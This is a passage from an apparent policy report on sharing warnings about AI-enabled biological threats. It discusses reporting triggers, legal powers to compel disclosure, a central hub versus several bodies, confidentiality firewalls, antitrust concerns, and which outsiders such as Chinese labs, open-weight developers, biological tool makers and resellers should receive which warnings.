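In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that officials should decide in advance which observations will trigger which actions. In 2023, after bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, he advised against alerting President Biden. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the trigger, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases. For AI, one of his triggers is evidence that someone without advanced training has used a model to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. He thinks finding such evidence requires independent testers rather than voluntary disclosure. He also criticizes the voluntary White House accord that several AI companies had just signed, because it largely lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough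 to act on.

As a fallback, Egan and colleagues would compel companies to share warnings if evidence emerged that voluntary sharing was failing, but a company that withholds a finding leaves little evidence. Employees may be the only people who can supply it, which strengthens the report's case for protecting whistleblowers. The government's legal power to compel sharing is also uncertain. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, and President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on advanced AI models. Critics said this stretched a defence law into peacetime regulation, and President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025. The Act's key powers expired that September, and Congress had not renewed them when Egan and colleagues wrote.

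Governments can also compel sharing indirectly. RAND describes four models for securing frontier AI: enforced standards for high-risk developers, a federal programme that authorizes developers to supply the government, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation supported by government intelligence. A federal programme could require developers to share biological warnings as a condition of authorization, though this would not influence a developer with no interest in government contracts.

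A narrow legal duty to report seems justified for credible signs that someone is preparing a biological weapon, and for strong evidence that a model gives much more help with making one than existing tools do. Such findings should be rare, so the burden would be small, and reporting them should not depend on one company's goodwill. Jailbreaks are too numerous for a 24-hour reporting rule, and most suspicious user behavior is too ambiguous. The law should also give the agency a deadline for deciding whether other developers need to know.

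### One hub or several?

Rosen and Covino want a single hub because an agency can give better warnings if it sees classified intelligence and companies' reports together. The failure to connect what the CIA and the FBI knew before September 2001 supports their argument. But a single hub gives thieves one target, and one slow official can delay everything. It would also add a step to warnings that don't need it, since one developer can share a jailbreak with another without an intelligence officer's help. Hersman would rather fill the gaps between existing bodies than centralize.

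The main benefit of a hub is that someone notices when two findings concern the same person or model. A shared index of brief entries would provide most of that benefit while letting each body keep the details to itself. The Forum could go on handling jailbreaks while a fusion centre handled suspected actors, and staff at either could see from the index that the other held something related. The index would need protection too, but thieves would learn much less from it than from the full files.

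The government may end up with a single hub without deciding to create one. Jay Clayton heads both ODNI and the task force designing the federal early-warning system, so he already oversees much of what Rosen and Covino proposed.

### Will companies confide in a body close to a regulator?

CSET's two candidates for receiving sensitive reports, CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, both belong to the Department of Commerce. After the Commerce Secretary's June 2026 order against Anthropic, companies may hesitate to report flaws in their own models to that department. ODNI does not regulate AI products, but a developer may not want to tell its European customers that it sends reports to the head of American intelligence.

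Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish anyone, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Hersman's firewall would similarly stop officials from using shared data for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". Read literally, this could keep the police from acting on a warning that someone is making a weapon. The firewall should protect the company that makes the report, not the person reported, and it should leave regulators free to use facts they learn elsewhere. Otherwise, a company that had carelessly released a dangerous model could share the evidence and then claim that nobody was allowed to use it.

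Under her proposal, companies would share patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and test results, but not identifiable user logs. This would protect innocent scientists but withhold a name that an agency may need. Sharing in two steps would serve both aims. A company would first describe the pattern without the name. If the description matched something in an agency's files, the agency could get the name through a legal order or, when lives were in immediate danger, through the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act.

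A federally funded research centre might be a good host for the channel. These centres are independent organizations that do long-term work for the government and may handle its sensitive data and companies' proprietary information. There were 44 of them in November 2025. Egan and colleagues recommend them as a source of technical talent, and they can usually pay staff more than an agency can. A centre could not fine a company or ban a model, but it would still depend on the government for money, so companies would want its confidentiality rules in a contract or a law.

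### Could members shut out their rivals?

In an industry body, members decide which competitors may join. A developer they refused would miss warnings, and it might also lose customers if buyers treated membership as a sign of safety. A consortium that certified its members, as in one of RAND's models, would add to their commercial advantage. Members may have honest reasons for refusing a company, since every new member makes a leak more likely and some companies are careless. But outsiders can't easily tell whether members refused a company for security reasons or to limit competition.

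Hersman would reduce the antitrust risk by combining companies' anonymized data inside the fusion centre, so that competitors would not exchange it directly. Joint governance could still give companies already in the channel a say in who joins. To limit that power, members could publish the security requirements for entry, meet those requirements themselves, and let someone who doesn't work for a competitor hear appeals. Companies should also be able to receive urgent warnings without joining, so that strict admission rules don't leave a rival's users or the public exposed.

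### Whom to include, and what to send them

Each kind of outsider could do something different with a warning, and each adds a different risk.

| Outsider | What it could do | Main risk | What to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers outside the Forum | Test their own models and look for the same user | More people know the secret | The same notices as members, under the same rules |
| Chinese laboratories | Strengthen the safeguards on their next models | The Chinese state could obtain the warning | A general description, through governments |
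| Developers that release their models' weights | Delay or change a release | If a flaw leaks after release, nobody can repair every copy | Findings about similar models, before release |
| Makers of biological tools | Restrict or monitor the use of a tool | Many have little experience with secrets | Notices about their own tools |
| Resellers | Identify a customer and close the account | They may alert the customer | Account details, when someone is ready to act |

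Including another large developer is easy to justify. A seventh company as careful as the other six would add only slightly to the risk of a leak, and a user banned by one of the six may go there next.

None of the six proposals sets out a way to include Chinese laboratories. Rosen and Covino treat Chinese AI development as a subject for intelligence collection, and CSET worries about the theft of American models. Caution is reasonable because Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and a detailed account of a model's biological abilities might interest a weapons programme. But Rosen and Covino also estimate that China's AI developers are seven to eight months behind the US frontier. If they are right, an ability that alarms an American developer could appear in a Chinese model within eight months, and its developer might not know to look for it. Governments could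 warn each other by naming the general kind of ability without describing the test that revealed it.

For models whose weights anyone can download, warnings are most valuable before release. Egan and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to take back a dangerous capability once the weights are out. Ortega leaves open whether his incident regime should cover these models, though he suggests that the companies hosting them might have to report incidents. A developer planning to release weights could receive findings about comparable models. In return, it could share its planned release date with the channel and run the tests that raised concern about those models. After release, warnings should go mainly to companies that host the model, and to agencies and DNA synthesis firms that can watch for the consequences.

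Makers of specialized biological tools would contribute information that another chatbot company could not. These tools are AI systems that help scientists analyse or design biological molecules. General-purpose AI agents can increasingly operate them. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that agents and tools together may have abilities that testers miss when they examine each one alone. It also said that frontier developers are not positioned to monitor the wider range of tools. A developer might see an agent's requests and a toolmaker might see how someone was using the tool, without either recognizing the whole project.

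Many biological tools are freely available, and their makers are often research groups that have no security staff and cannot recall a tool once people have downloaded it. It would be safer for an intermediary to hold the detailed warning and contact only the makers whose tools were involved. IBBIS, which already decides who may see the hazardous data from the DNA screening study, might be able to do this.

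DNA synthesis firms should be able to send warnings as well as receive them. Another of Panjabi's triggers is an order for a worrying AI-generated sequence. The firm that received the order might be the only organization that knew about it, and the developer whose model helped design the sequence would want to search its own records.

Resellers need different treatment depending on how they got their access. A cloud company that sells a model under contract can receive warnings under the same contract, which can require it to check its customers, keep the warning secret and respond within a day. Unofficial resellers are much riskier to warn. The operator of the virus platform got accounts through them, and some sell concealment as part of the service, so a warning could reach the suspect within the hour. A developer that finds one should usually tell an agency first and agree on when to close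 the accounts. But if an account is getting dangerous answers, the developer should close it immediately, even if that alerts the suspect.
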